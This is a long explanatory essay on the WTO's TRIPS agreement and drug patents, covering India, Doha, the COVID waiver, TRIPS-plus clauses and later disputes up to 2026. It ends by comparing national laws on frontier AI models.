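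A second set of amendments in 2002 lengthened patents to 20 years and revised the rules on compulsory licences. The third, in 2005, extended product patents to medicines and farm chemicals from 1 January of that year. More than 12,000 mailbox applications were awaiting examination, according to *Country Reports January 2005* (2005), a summary by the law firm Altacit. Parliament let Indian companies that already made the drugs in question continue after a patent was granted, in return for a reasonable royalty.

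India used the full ten years TRIPS allowed and did not grant patents on medicines until 2005. Brazil granted them from 1997 and Argentina from 2000, although both could also have waited until 2005. The United States had been pressuring both countries, so their early compliance is weak evidence of how well TRIPS worked by itself.

### Retaliation in other sectors

If India had ignored the ruling, the United States could have asked the WTO for permission to withdraw trade concessions worth as much as American companies were losing. Under WTO rules, the complaining country should first suspend obligations of the same kind, in this case on patents. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it may suspend other intellectual property obligations, and only then obligations under a different agreement, such as the one on goods.

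In 1998 Indians owned few American patents, so the United States would have put little pressure on India by refusing to protect them. If arbitrators had valued the American loss at $60 million a year, the United States could probably have justified tariffs that cut its imports of Indian shirts by that amount. Indian shirt makers would then have had a reason to lobby for a patent law, as Brazilian paper makers had in 1988, except that this time arbitrators would have limited the retaliation. No WTO member has withdrawn concessions over a patent breach. That might mean the threat works, or that governments consider such cases too small to be worth a trade dispute.

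A small country can put little pressure on a large trading partner by raising tariffs. Ecuador won a case against the European Community's banana rules in the 1990s, but it bought so little from Europe that Europeans would barely have noticed higher tariffs. The tariffs would also have made European machines and materials more expensive for Ecuadorian factories. Ecuador asked instead to stop protecting European intellectual property. In 2000 arbitrators allowed it to suspend concessions worth $201.6 million a year, partly by withdrawing protection from European sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical indications.

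Antigua and Barbuda won similar permission against the United States in 2007 in a dispute over online gambling. It had claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $21 million a year in retaliation. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to suspend intellectual property obligations if its total retaliation exceeded a certain amount. Brazil published a list of possible measures that included suspending patents on medicines. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers.

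None of the three had carried out the threat by 2015. Ecuador and Brazil had settled, and Antigua was still trying to get a settlement. The right is hard to use because a company would have to build a factory to make copies that it could sell only until the dispute ended, and usually only at home. Brazil's large drug industry might have done so, which probably made Brazil's threat more believable than Antigua's. Still, because of TRIPS, developing countries could threaten to take away something that rich countries valued.

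### Compliance on paper and in practice

Patent laws changed a great deal. Park (2008), in *International Patent Protection*, scored the strength of patent laws in 122 countries from 0 to 5, with up to one point each for the fields covered, the length of protection, membership of treaties, the absence of limits on owners' rights, and legal means of enforcement. The average rose from 2.58 in 1995 to 3.34 in 2005, and India's score rose from 1.23 to 3.76. Part of the increase is automatic, because joining TRIPS earns points. The index also gives credit for a law that lets judges stop an infringer, even if they never do.

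In 2007 the Swiss company Roche received an Indian patent on erlotinib, a lung cancer drug. In January 2008 the Indian company Cipla began selling a copy at about a third of Roche's price. Roche asked the Delhi High Court to stop the sales until the trial, and the court refused, partly because patients would have had to pay more. In November 2015 the court held that Cipla had infringed the patent and ordered it to account for its profits, but did not stop the sales because the patent was due to expire in four months. None of this clearly broke TRIPS, which requires countries to give judges the power to stop an infringer but lets the judges decide when to use it. India's score on Park's index would be the same if the court had stopped Cipla's sales in the first week.

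Protection for drug trial results is even harder to judge. RAPS's *WTO Reviews India's Trade Policies* (2015) reports that, according to the WTO's review, India was said to protect these results under its Official Secrets Act, but the extent of enforcement was unclear.

Some of the poorest countries, by contrast, had stronger patent laws than TRIPS required. By 2002 most African countries on the United Nations list of least developed countries already allowed patents on medicines, although TRIPS did not yet require it. Many had kept colonial laws or belonged to a regional patent organization that granted such patents for all its members. Yet companies often did not apply for them. Attaran and Gillespie-White (2001), in *Do Patents for Antiretroviral Drugs Constrain Access to AIDS Treatment in Africa?*, looked for patents on 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries. Out of 795 possible combinations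 of drug and country, they found patents in 172, or 22 percent. But South Africa, which had one of the largest numbers of patients and the biggest drug market, had patents on most of the drugs.

The number of WTO complaints is a poor measure of compliance. Governments had brought about 500 disputes by the end of 2015, and fewer than 40 involved TRIPS. There may have been few TRIPS disputes because most countries complied, because governments preferred private pressure, or because weak enforcement is hard to prove. A 2009 case gives some support to the last explanation. The United States failed to convince a panel that China's thresholds for prosecuting copyright piracy and counterfeiting were too high, because it had too little evidence about what counted as a commercial scale in Chinese markets. It is much easier to prove that a country lacks a required law, as in the Indian case.

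### Drug prices in India

Before 2005, developing countries warned that patents would make medicines much more expensive, while the large drug companies expected little change. *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, 2006) predicted the effect for fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that dozens of Indian firms were copying. The study used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how buyers responded to price changes, then calculated what would happen if patents forced every Indian version of four of these drugs off the market.

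They predicted that without price controls, the foreign companies would raise their prices by 100 to 400 percent. Even with price controls, India would lose about $305 million a year, equal to half of all sales in the wider class of antibiotics in 2000. Indian firms would lose about $50 million of this in profits, and consumers would lose the rest. The foreign companies would gain only $19.6 million in extra profit that might pay for research, so India would lose more than $15 for every dollar they gained.

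Consumers would have lost this much even at fixed prices, probably because removing the Indian brands would have made the drugs harder to find. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that buyers who could not get an Indian brand of one antibiotic would often choose an Indian brand of a different one over a foreign brand of the same drug. They thought the likely reason was that Indian companies supplied more pharmacies. A foreign owner could have prevented much of this loss by licensing an Indian company.

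The measured effect was far smaller. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, linked Indian patents to sales of the drugs they covered. They compared prices before and after each patent decision with prices of drugs still awaiting one, which was possible because India's patent office decided on different drugs at different times. A patent raised a drug's price by an average of 3 to 6 percent. The increase was larger for newer drugs and for drugs that only one firm made when the patent system began. Patents had little effect on quantities sold or the number of firms in the market.

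The two studies examined different events, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The simulation removed all the Indian competitors, whereas the 2005 law let companies that already made a drug continue, and the fluoroquinolones were too old for the mailbox. Some Indian patents also covered only a particular form of a drug or a way of making it, so rivals could avoid them. Price regulation and the possibility of a compulsory licence may have restrained patent owners as well. Duggan and colleagues could not measure how much each factor contributed, but the number of firms hardly changed, which suggests that continued competition was the main reason.

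However, the small average increase is a weak guide to the long run. Comparing prices before and after a patent works best for drugs that were already on sale. If a company patented a new drug in India before anyone copied it, there was never a competitive price to compare against. Such drugs make up a growing share of the market as older ones go out of use, and the larger increase for drugs with a single producer suggests that patents may raise their prices more. Chaudhuri and colleagues' prediction may prove more accurate for these drugs than it was for the first drugs India patented.

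### New drugs, research and technology

Patents can also affect whether a drug reaches a country. Kyle and Qian (2014), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Access to Innovation*, studied drug launches, prices and sales in 60 countries between 2000 and 2013. They relied on the differences in TRIPS deadlines between countries, so the same drug could get a patent in one country and not in another for reasons unrelated to the drug. They found that a drug was unlikely to go on sale in a country where it had no patent. Among drugs on sale, those with patents cost more but also sold more, and the price difference was smaller in poorer countries.

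This seriously challenges the view that a country without patents simply gets cheap copies. Someone has to register the drug, persuade doctors to prescribe it and supply pharmacies, and there may be no company willing to pay for this if its rivals can share the benefit. India was unusual in having many firms ready to do so. Some doubt about the result remains despite the deadlines, because countries that reached them in 2000 and 2005 were changing other trade and health policies in the same years.

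*Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) followed 642 drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. It found that longer and stronger patents brought drugs to market sooner, but price controls delayed them. A government that controls prices to offset the cost of patents may therefore wait longer for new medicines.

The evidence that TRIPS produced more research is weaker. *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (Kyle and McGahan, 2012) compared research on different diseases as patent protection spread. Research on a disease increased when rich countries where it was common adopted patents. The paper found no such increase when developing countries adopted them, and no increase in research on diseases found mainly in the poorest countries. Markets in developing countries seem to have been too small to prompt the extra drug research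 expected from Chin and Grossman's model.

Supporters of TRIPS had also promised that companies would share more technology with countries that protected it. Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006) tested this in *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* with confidential data on American multinationals and their foreign subsidiaries. They compared each subsidiary before and after patent reform in 16 countries that strengthened their laws between 1982 and 1999. The royalties that subsidiaries paid their parent companies for technology rose at the time of the reforms, and by more than 30 percent where the parent had relied heavily on patents.

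The subsidiaries of these patent-reliant companies also spent more on research, and foreigners filed more patent applications in the reforming countries. Both increases suggest that the higher royalties paid for new technology, rather than just higher prices for the same technology. But the technology went to companies that the Americans already owned, so the study doesn't show that local competitors learned anything from it. A later study by the same economists and Kamal Saggi found that industrial output also grew in the reforming countries and that they began exporting new kinds of goods, which suggests wider benefits.

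The 16 countries included South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and China, but none of the least developed countries. A subsidiary in South Korea could hire engineers to adapt an American process, but a country with few engineers and no local factory would have much less to offer the same investor. The technology study therefore gives the poorest countries little reason to give up their exemption before 2034.

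## Resistance to TRIPS and pressure to go beyond it, 1996 to 2026

Few governments treated the TRIPS standards as final. Rich countries had wanted stronger protection than they got, and many developing countries hoped to limit what they had conceded. Yu (2004) observed in *Currents and Crosscurrents in the International Intellectual Property Regime* that, ten years after the signing, developing countries felt threatened because the United States and the European Union were using bilateral trade deals to raise protection again. Patent and copyright owners also felt threatened, because a United Nations agency had urged WTO members in 2003 to start talks on replacing TRIPS.

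Each side also looked for organizations that suited it better. Rich countries took their next proposals, on copyright and the internet, back to WIPO, where governments agreed on two treaties in 1996.

### Health, biodiversity and human rights bodies

Developing countries and health campaigners took their complaints to organizations that do not deal with trade. In *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, Helfer (2009) calls this strategy "regime shifting", another name for forum shifting. Health ministries represent governments at the World Health Organization (WHO), and they had less reason than trade ministries to give up cheap medicines in return for clothing exports. In 1999 WHO members resolved that public health should come first in drug policy. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights voted 52 to 0, with the United States abstaining, for a resolution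 on access to AIDS drugs.

Another complaint, raised in biodiversity talks, was that companies were patenting products derived from plants that farmers and healers in poorer countries had used for generations, often without paying them. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognized each state's rights over its genetic resources. Developing countries then wanted patent applicants to disclose the source of such resources. They could not get this rule into TRIPS, but in May 2024, 25 years after Colombia first raised the idea at WIPO, WIPO members adopted a treaty requiring disclosure.

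None of the health, biodiversity and human rights bodies could amend TRIPS or authorize tariffs. Moving patents to the GATT had given the United States a way to punish countries, but developing countries mostly gained resolutions from these other bodies, which they could quote when they returned to the WTO.

### The Doha Declaration

By 2001 the AIDS epidemic had made drug patents a political embarrassment for rich countries. South Africa had passed a law in 1997 that would let it import patented medicines from wherever they were cheapest. About 40 drug companies sued to block it, and the American government pressed South Africa to change it. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of HIV drugs for $350 per patient a year, when the same treatment cost more than $10,000 in the United States. The companies dropped their lawsuit that April. In October, after somebody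 mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, US officials threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic, and Bayer cut its price by almost half.

Trade ministers met in Doha, Qatar, the following month. Rich countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks, after an attempt in Seattle had collapsed in 1999, and they needed the consent of developing countries. African governments and their allies could therefore use issue linkage, which had helped rich countries get TRIPS, to insist on a statement about medicines.

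The ministers declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that each country may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as an emergency. They also gave the poorest countries until 2016 to begin protecting drug patents, a deadline later extended to 2033.

Most of this was already in TRIPS, which had never limited the grounds for a licence on medicines. But a health minister who issued one in 1999 risked an American accusation of breaking the rules, and after Doha that accusation was harder to make. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil all issued licences for HIV drugs between 2003 and 2007. The declaration probably helped, though cheap Indian drugs had also become easier to find. American pressure continued, and in 2007 USTR moved Thailand to its priority watch list. It cited the licences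 among its concerns, while accepting that WTO rules allowed them.

The ministers left for later the question of how a country without drug factories could use a compulsory licence. The solution they eventually adopted, now Article 31*bis*, requires both the importing and the exporting country to notify the WTO, and the manufacturer to make only the quantity ordered and mark it to prevent resale elsewhere. A Canadian company used the procedure to send HIV drugs to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009, and nobody is known to have completed it since. Some governments had still not accepted the amendment when the South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) called for giving them more time to do so.

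### Section 3(d) and the Novartis case

Few countries made as much use of the freedom TRIPS leaves them as India did. When its parliament allowed patents on medicines in 2005, it also rewrote section 3(d) of the Patents Act so that a new form of a known substance counts as an invention only if it works significantly better. Critics use the term "evergreening" for prolonging a company's protection with later patents on such forms.

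The most important case under section 3(d) concerned imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the Swiss company Novartis sells as Glivec. Novartis had patented the molecule in other countries in the 1990s, when India granted no drug patents. In 1998 it applied through India's mailbox for a patent on one crystal form of a salt of the drug. The patent office refused the application in 2006. Novartis then challenged section 3(d) itself, but the Madras High Court upheld the section in 2007 and ruled that it had no power to decide whether Indian law complied with TRIPS.

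India's Supreme Court ruled against Novartis on 1 April 2013, holding that a medicine counts as more effective only if it treats the disease better. Novartis had shown that its crystals flowed more easily, were more stable and absorbed less moisture, which help with manufacturing but don't make the drug treat leukaemia any better. It had also shown that the body took up 30 percent more of the drug in this form. The court said that better uptake might count in some cases, but Novartis had offered no evidence that it benefited patients. Indian companies could therefore keep selling the drug for about $175 a month, compared with about $2,600 for Novartis's version, Glivec. Novartis said it gave Glivec free to most of its Indian patients.

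Critics of section 3(d) argue that it discourages useful small improvements, such as a version of a drug that survives heat. They also think it breaks Article 27, which forbids discrimination between fields of technology, because the section imposes an extra test that falls mainly on medicines and chemicals. Its defenders answer that TRIPS does not define an inventive step, so India may decide that an ordinary new crystal form doesn't involve one.

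No WTO panel has ruled on whether India's section 3(d) complies with TRIPS. The United States criticized the section in its Special 301 reviews for years but never brought a case. One possible reason is that a ruling in India's favour would have encouraged other countries to copy the section, as the Philippines had already done in 2008. A country that legislates early can therefore influence others even if it has little trade leverage, at least where a treaty leaves the choice open.

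### The COVID-19 decision

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, designs and trade secrets for products used against COVID-19. The European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom opposed the proposal. The United States supported a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines.

Ministers agreed to a much narrower exception on 17 June 2022. For five years, a developing country may let its companies make patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export any share of them to other developing countries. The decision waived, for these vaccines, the rule that a compulsory licence must mainly serve the domestic market. Ministers set a six-month deadline for deciding whether to include tests and treatments, but WTO members never agreed to include them.

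Suppose a company in Senegal had wanted to copy an mRNA vaccine in July 2022. Its government could have licensed the patents, but the company would also have needed to know how to wrap the genetic material in tiny droplets of fat and how to test each batch. The vaccine makers kept much of this knowledge secret, and the decision did not require them to share it. The company would also have needed to find buyers when manufacturers already had more doses than they could sell. By early 2024, no government had told the WTO that it was using the decision.

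The drug companies had argued from the start that factories and expertise were scarcer than permission to use patents, and the fact that no one used the decision fits their view. But it doesn't prove them right, because campaigners had asked for an earlier and broader waiver. They asked for it in 2020, when a company might still have had time to build a factory before demand fell, and they wanted it to cover trade secrets as well as patents.

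### What TRIPS-plus clauses add

While developing countries defended the choices that TRIPS left them, the United States and the European Union signed trade agreements that removed some of those choices. Obligations that go beyond TRIPS are called TRIPS-plus. The United States included them in agreements with Jordan in 2000, Singapore and Chile in 2003, and more than a dozen other countries over the following years.

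Three kinds of clause matter most for medicines. The first lengthens a patent to make up for delays. The second, data exclusivity, stops a drug regulator from relying on the original company's trial results to approve a copy. The third, patent linkage, stops the regulator from approving a copy while a patent on the drug is in force.

Suppose a company applied for a patent on a heart drug in March 2010 and the regulator approved the drug in March 2022. The table shows when a competitor could start selling a copy in different circumstances. The details are invented but resemble those in American agreements.

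| Clause | What happens | Copies on sale under TRIPS alone | Copies on sale with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for delay beyond five years | The patent office takes seven years to grant the patent | March 2030 | March 2032 |
| Five years of data exclusivity | A court revokes the patent in March 2024 | March 2024 | March 2027 |
| Patent linkage | A competitor is ready in March 2025, but a court doesn't revoke the patent until March 2028 | March 2025, at the risk of a lawsuit | March 2028 |

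Data exclusivity can keep copies of a drug off a country's market even if nobody patented the drug there. A competitor could avoid it by repeating the clinical trials, but this would be expensive, and doctors would have to give some patients a placebo or an inferior treatment despite already knowing that the drug worked.

### Why TRIPS-plus clauses spread

Bilateral talks gave rich countries an advantage they no longer had at the WTO. Chile could not rely on India and Brazil to block a proposal, as it could in Geneva, and it had to consider its own exports to the United States. Yu describes rich countries using their economic strength to get weaker partners, one at a time, to "ratchet up" protection. Once a few countries had secured better access to the American market, their competitors had more reason to want the same deal.

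Each agreement also made the next one easier. *The Harmonization Myth in International Intellectual Property Law* (Rajec, 2020) describes how new minimum standards in one bilateral agreement reappear in later ones and eventually in regional agreements. This avoided the difficult process of amending TRIPS.

Because of the TRIPS rule on equal treatment of foreigners, companies from other countries also benefited from these deals, but each deal bound only the governments that signed it. Chile's promise of data exclusivity did not oblige Peru to change its law, so American negotiators asked Peru separately.

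The Trans-Pacific Partnership suggests that the United States wanted these clauses more than most of its partners did. Twelve countries signed it in February 2016, and the United States withdrew the following January. The other eleven went ahead but suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property, including compensation for patent delays. Most of these governments had evidently accepted the clauses to get access to the American market. They suspended the provisions instead of deleting them partly because they hoped the United States would come back.

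Some of the resistance came from Democrats in the US Congress, who obtained weaker drug clauses in agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama in 2007. The new agreement with Canada and Mexico would have given ten years of data exclusivity to biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, but Democrats removed that clause in 2019. The pressure for TRIPS-plus clauses therefore depended on who controlled Congress as well as on the size of the American market.

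### Did the later agreements harmonize anything?

Rajec thinks it is a myth that supporters of stronger protection wanted harmonization, although they usually gave it as their goal, arguing that differences between national laws get in the way of trade. She argues that rich countries regularly chose a higher standard that only some countries would adopt over a lower one that everyone would share. While negotiators were settling the minimum copyright term in TRIPS, for example, European governments were preparing to add 20 years to their own terms.

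Rajec also compares the minimum standards in TRIPS with the Paris Convention's priority period. Every member of the Convention gives inventors exactly twelve months to apply abroad, so governments can agree on an identical rule when they want one. But TRIPS sets a minimum patent term and no maximum. Clauses that lengthen patents to compensate for delays create new differences, because the length of each patent depends on how fast a particular office worked. Rajec sees value in some variety, since nobody knows the ideal patent term and countries could learn from one another.

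The best reply is that the rules can make laws more alike whatever their supporters wanted. For example, if drug patents last 0, 7, 10, 15 and 20 years in five countries, TRIPS brings all five up to 20. The gap between the longest and shortest terms falls from 20 years to zero. If later agreements raise two of the countries to 25, the gap widens to five years, which is still only a quarter of what it was before TRIPS. Rajec herself accepts that TRIPS had a strong harmonizing effect.

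Rajec's argument is more convincing about the bilateral agreements that followed. Chile's data exclusivity rule made its law more like American law but less like the law of neighbours without one, so whether it counts as harmonization depends on which countries one compares. Her evidence also explains why rich countries never pressed for a maximum standard, which would have made laws more uniform but prevented those countries from asking for stronger protection.

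### Why identical patent rules failed

WIPO tried twice to get countries to adopt the same rules on the content of patent law. The first attempt began in the 1980s and reached a diplomatic conference in The Hague in 1991. Its hardest question was who should get the patent when two people independently make the same invention.

Suppose Ana invents a pump in January and applies for a patent in December, while Ben invents the same pump in June and applies in July. Almost every country would have given the patent to Ben, who applied first. The United States would usually have given it to Ana if she had kept working on the invention and could prove when she invented it, perhaps with a signed laboratory notebook. Many American independent inventors and universities wanted to keep this rule because they feared that large companies with patent departments would always apply first.

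The American government had been willing to consider giving up the rule as part of a wider bargain. In January 1994 it announced that it would keep the rule for the time being, and the talks ended without a treaty. When it signed TRIPS three months later, it was asking dozens of countries to rewrite their patent laws while keeping the rule that set its own law apart.

WIPO then returned to easier subjects. In 2000 its members agreed on the Patent Law Treaty, which simplifies forms and procedures, and in 2001 they started work on a Substantive Patent Law Treaty that would define what qualifies for a patent. Brazil, Argentina and others wanted the new treaty to protect their freedom to make exceptions for public health and to require applicants to disclose the origin of genetic material. The United States, Japan and Europe preferred to start with a few technical definitions. In 2004 Argentina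 and Brazil also proposed a "Development Agenda", which would make WIPO pay more attention to the needs of poorer countries. By 2006 the members could not even agree on a work plan for the treaty, and they have never adopted it.

Rich countries could not have settled everything among themselves either. American law gives inventors a year after publishing an invention to apply for a patent, while European law generally allows no such delay. A professor who presents a discovery at a conference in May and applies in June can therefore get an American patent but not a European one.

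In 2011 Congress ended the first-to-invent rule for applications filed from March 2013. No treaty required the change. Large companies that already filed early to protect their rights abroad had supported it, and it removed expensive disputes over who had invented something first. Congress mentioned harmonization as one benefit. But the United States still lets inventors file within a year of publishing, so the professor would have the same problem today.

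### TRIPS without a working appeals court

The WTO's ability to enforce TRIPS weakened after the United States began blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019. Third World Network, an organization that follows trade talks for developing countries, said it was still paralysed in 2026. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the decision from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't rule. If India had been able to block the decision this way in 1997, the United States could not have got the WTO's permission to retaliate over the mailbox.

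Some governments have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the European Union against China, finding that China had violated TRIPS through its courts' policy of forbidding owners of mobile phone patents to pursue lawsuits in other countries. Countries that have joined the arrangement can therefore still get binding decisions in patent disputes with each other, but the United States has not joined.

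TRIPS standards may remain influential even without the WTO. Abbott (2025), in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*, argues that they have become a kind of "common law" of intellectual property. He means a shared commercial understanding of what governments and companies may expect, like the customs merchants once developed among themselves, rather than rules that bind states without their consent. Countries have written the standards into their own laws, which are hard to change because so many interest groups have a say. Later trade agreements also repeat the standards.

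Abbott suggests that governments might move TRIPS to WIPO or turn it into a separate treaty. A new set of standards would be much harder to negotiate, partly because industry would use the occasion to ask for more, as it did in failed talks on counterfeiting between 2007 and 2011. He also mentions threats to the existing standards, such as the United States canceling Chinese companies' patents on national security grounds and China doing the same to American companies' patents.

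The WTO's routine work somewhat supports Abbott's view that the standards have become normal. Governments submitted 116 notifications of intellectual property laws in 2024. These notifications increasingly concern changes to existing laws rather than first attempts to comply. According to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026), the TRIPS Council finished reviewing Samoa's laws in November 2026 and began reviewing Vanuatu's.

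But keeping a law is easier than adopting one, as India's long delay over drug patents showed. The country's patent law now has domestic supporters, including Indian companies with patents of their own, so it may well survive without outside pressure, though India might not have adopted it without that pressure. Abbott's argument is stronger as a prediction that countries will keep the existing standards than as an explanation of how they would accept new ones.

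### The Yaoundé conference

In March 2026, trade ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, let one of the 1994 compromises in TRIPS lapse. It had postponed complaints against policies that break no rule but deprive another country of benefits it expected. The postponement was meant to last five years, but WTO members had kept extending it.

In the 1990s, Canada worried that such a complaint could target its drug price controls. Suppose Canada lowers the maximum price of a patented Swiss drug. TRIPS does not forbid price controls, but Switzerland might argue that they take away the income it expected Canadian patents to bring. If a panel agreed, Canada could keep the controls but would have to reach a settlement, which usually means compensation.

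*The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (Gervais, 2026) reports that the United States and Switzerland had long wanted to allow non-violation complaints under TRIPS, while India, African countries and many others wanted to rule them out. At the Yaoundé conference, the issue became linked to a dispute over customs duties on digital transmissions. The United States wanted a permanent ban on these duties, which Brazil and Turkey blocked. IISD, a sustainable development research institute, also describes the two issues as linked. The conference ended on 30 March with no decision on either.

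Lawyers disagree about whether governments may now bring such complaints. Gervais thinks they may, but would find it very hard to win because TRIPS does not promise anyone a particular level of sales. Gervais expects the lapse to matter mostly as a threat in bilateral talks. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Pending the Moratorium* that the complaints remain unavailable until WTO members agree on their scope. The General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, could restore the ban on complaints, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting in October 2026 produced no concrete decisions.

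### The agreement between the United States and Malaysia

The United States has meanwhile signed trade agreements with much weaker procedures for settling disputes. Its agreement with Malaysia, signed on 26 October 2025, requires Malaysia to protect intellectual property robustly, including through criminal penalties and border checks against copyright and trademark infringement. The agreement uses the TRIPS definition of intellectual property, as Abbott's theory would predict.

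Unlike the WTO's rules, Article 7.4 of the agreement lets a government that thinks the other has broken it act under its own domestic law. That government should consult the other side first "when practicable", but no panel decides who is right or limits the penalty. The same article leaves both countries free to impose extra tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. Article 7.5 lets either country end the agreement with 180 days' notice.

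These terms weaken Malaysia's reason to comply, because Article 7.4 lets the United States impose new tariffs even if Malaysia keeps every promise. The terms apply equally to both countries, but Malaysia depends far more on the American market than the United States does on Malaysia's.

The agreement was in doubt within months. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose broad tariffs. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* explains that the whole agreement had depended on those tariffs, because Malaysia received relief from them in return. In March Malaysia's trade minister called the agreement "no longer applicable", but RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reported that neither government had formally ended it. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports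 that by July the minister was again discussing whether to ratify it.

By November the United States had proposed new tariffs. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the minister objected, saying the United States had promised Malaysia a 19 percent rate and that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early. The agreement provided no panel to hear Malaysia's complaint.

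### The Section 301 case against Vietnam

Governments that signed TRIPS hoping to end unilateral American threats got less than they wanted. In 1994 Congress amended American law so that USTR could find a country's protection inadequate even if the country complied with TRIPS. A WTO panel accepted Section 301 itself in 1999, but only because the United States had promised to wait for WTO rulings before deciding that another member had broken WTO rules. That promise did not clearly cover complaints that a country's policies were merely "unreasonable".

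On 30 April 2026 USTR named Vietnam a priority foreign country, its most serious category, which it had not used for 13 years. On 29 May it opened a Section 301 investigation into what it called Vietnam's "persistent failure" to deal with long-standing concerns (USTR, 2026). USTR acknowledged that Vietnam had recently taken some steps, but it wanted lasting enforcement that would deter future infringement. Its notice included a proposed determination, so the government had set out a provisional conclusion before it received public comments (USTR, 2026).

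South Korea could settle the 1985 case by promising new laws, but USTR's complaint against Vietnam is largely about enforcement, so whether Vietnam has done enough is more open to dispute.

The inquiry's original deadline was the end of November. The Nation Thailand's *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026) reports that on 10 November USTR moved it to 28 February 2027 because the issues were complex. Vietnam was negotiating a wider trade agreement at the time and already faced a 12.5 percent tariff over goods made with forced labour. USTR had announced no penalty over intellectual property by early December.

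American producers of steel, seafood, plywood, solar panels and wood products had asked for new duties in the case. These companies compete with Vietnamese exports and have no obvious stake in Vietnam's patent or copyright enforcement. Makers of shoes and clothing opposed further tariffs, as did Tesla and Samsung. In the 1988 Brazil case, drug companies had asked for sanctions because they wanted a patent law, so they had a reason to support lifting the duties once they got one. A plywood company would gain from tariffs however well Vietnam enforced its laws, so better enforcement alone may not satisfy the companies asking for tariffs.

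## National AI safety rules and the influence of early legislators, 2023 to 2026

No treaty sets minimum standards for AI models as TRIPS does for patents, so developers of frontier models must follow each government's own rules. By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on such models, though New York's and Illinois's would not take effect until January 2027. China's rules dealt mainly with the content that AI services produce. Japan had a law without penalties, and the United Kingdom relied on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

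### What each government requires

Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. California, New York and South Korea set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. The European Commission may therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it may argue that the model is not among the most capable.

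| | Coverage | Testing | Incident reporting | Security | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Evaluation, including adversarial tests | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
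| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶; most duties apply only with revenue above $500 million | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Framework must cover theft of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
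| South Korea | Models above 10²⁶ that meet further criteria | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | A system for responding to incidents; no fixed deadline | No separate duty to protect weights | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| China | Generative AI services open to the public; no computing threshold | Security assessment if the service could sway public opinion | Illegal content, plus general cybersecurity incidents | General cybersecurity and data laws | Set by those laws; officials may suspend the service | August 2023 |
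| Japan | AI businesses in general; no threshold | None required | None required | None specific to models | None | September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier models | Voluntary | None specific to models | None specific to models | None | None |

The EU entries follow the European Commission's *General FAQ*, except for the maximum fine, which comes from The Corporate Times' *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI* (2025). The California and New York entries follow the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and a New York State Senate bill (2026). The Asian entries summarize South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, China's 2023 measures on generative AI, and Japan's AI Promotion Act.

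"Testing" means very different things in these laws. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art tools and to reduce the risks they find. California requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. The law lists ten topics that the framework must address but sets no minimum standard. If a company promises to have outside biologists test every model and then skips them once, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from it, while a company that promises only a short internal test complies by running that test.

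The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes. But under California's approach, the most careful company makes the most commitments and so has the most it could violate. Any company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

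China has come closer to setting a numerical pass mark. Under official guidance from 2024, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable. Most of the risks listed in the guidance concern political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could therefore pass and still help someone attack a power company's network.

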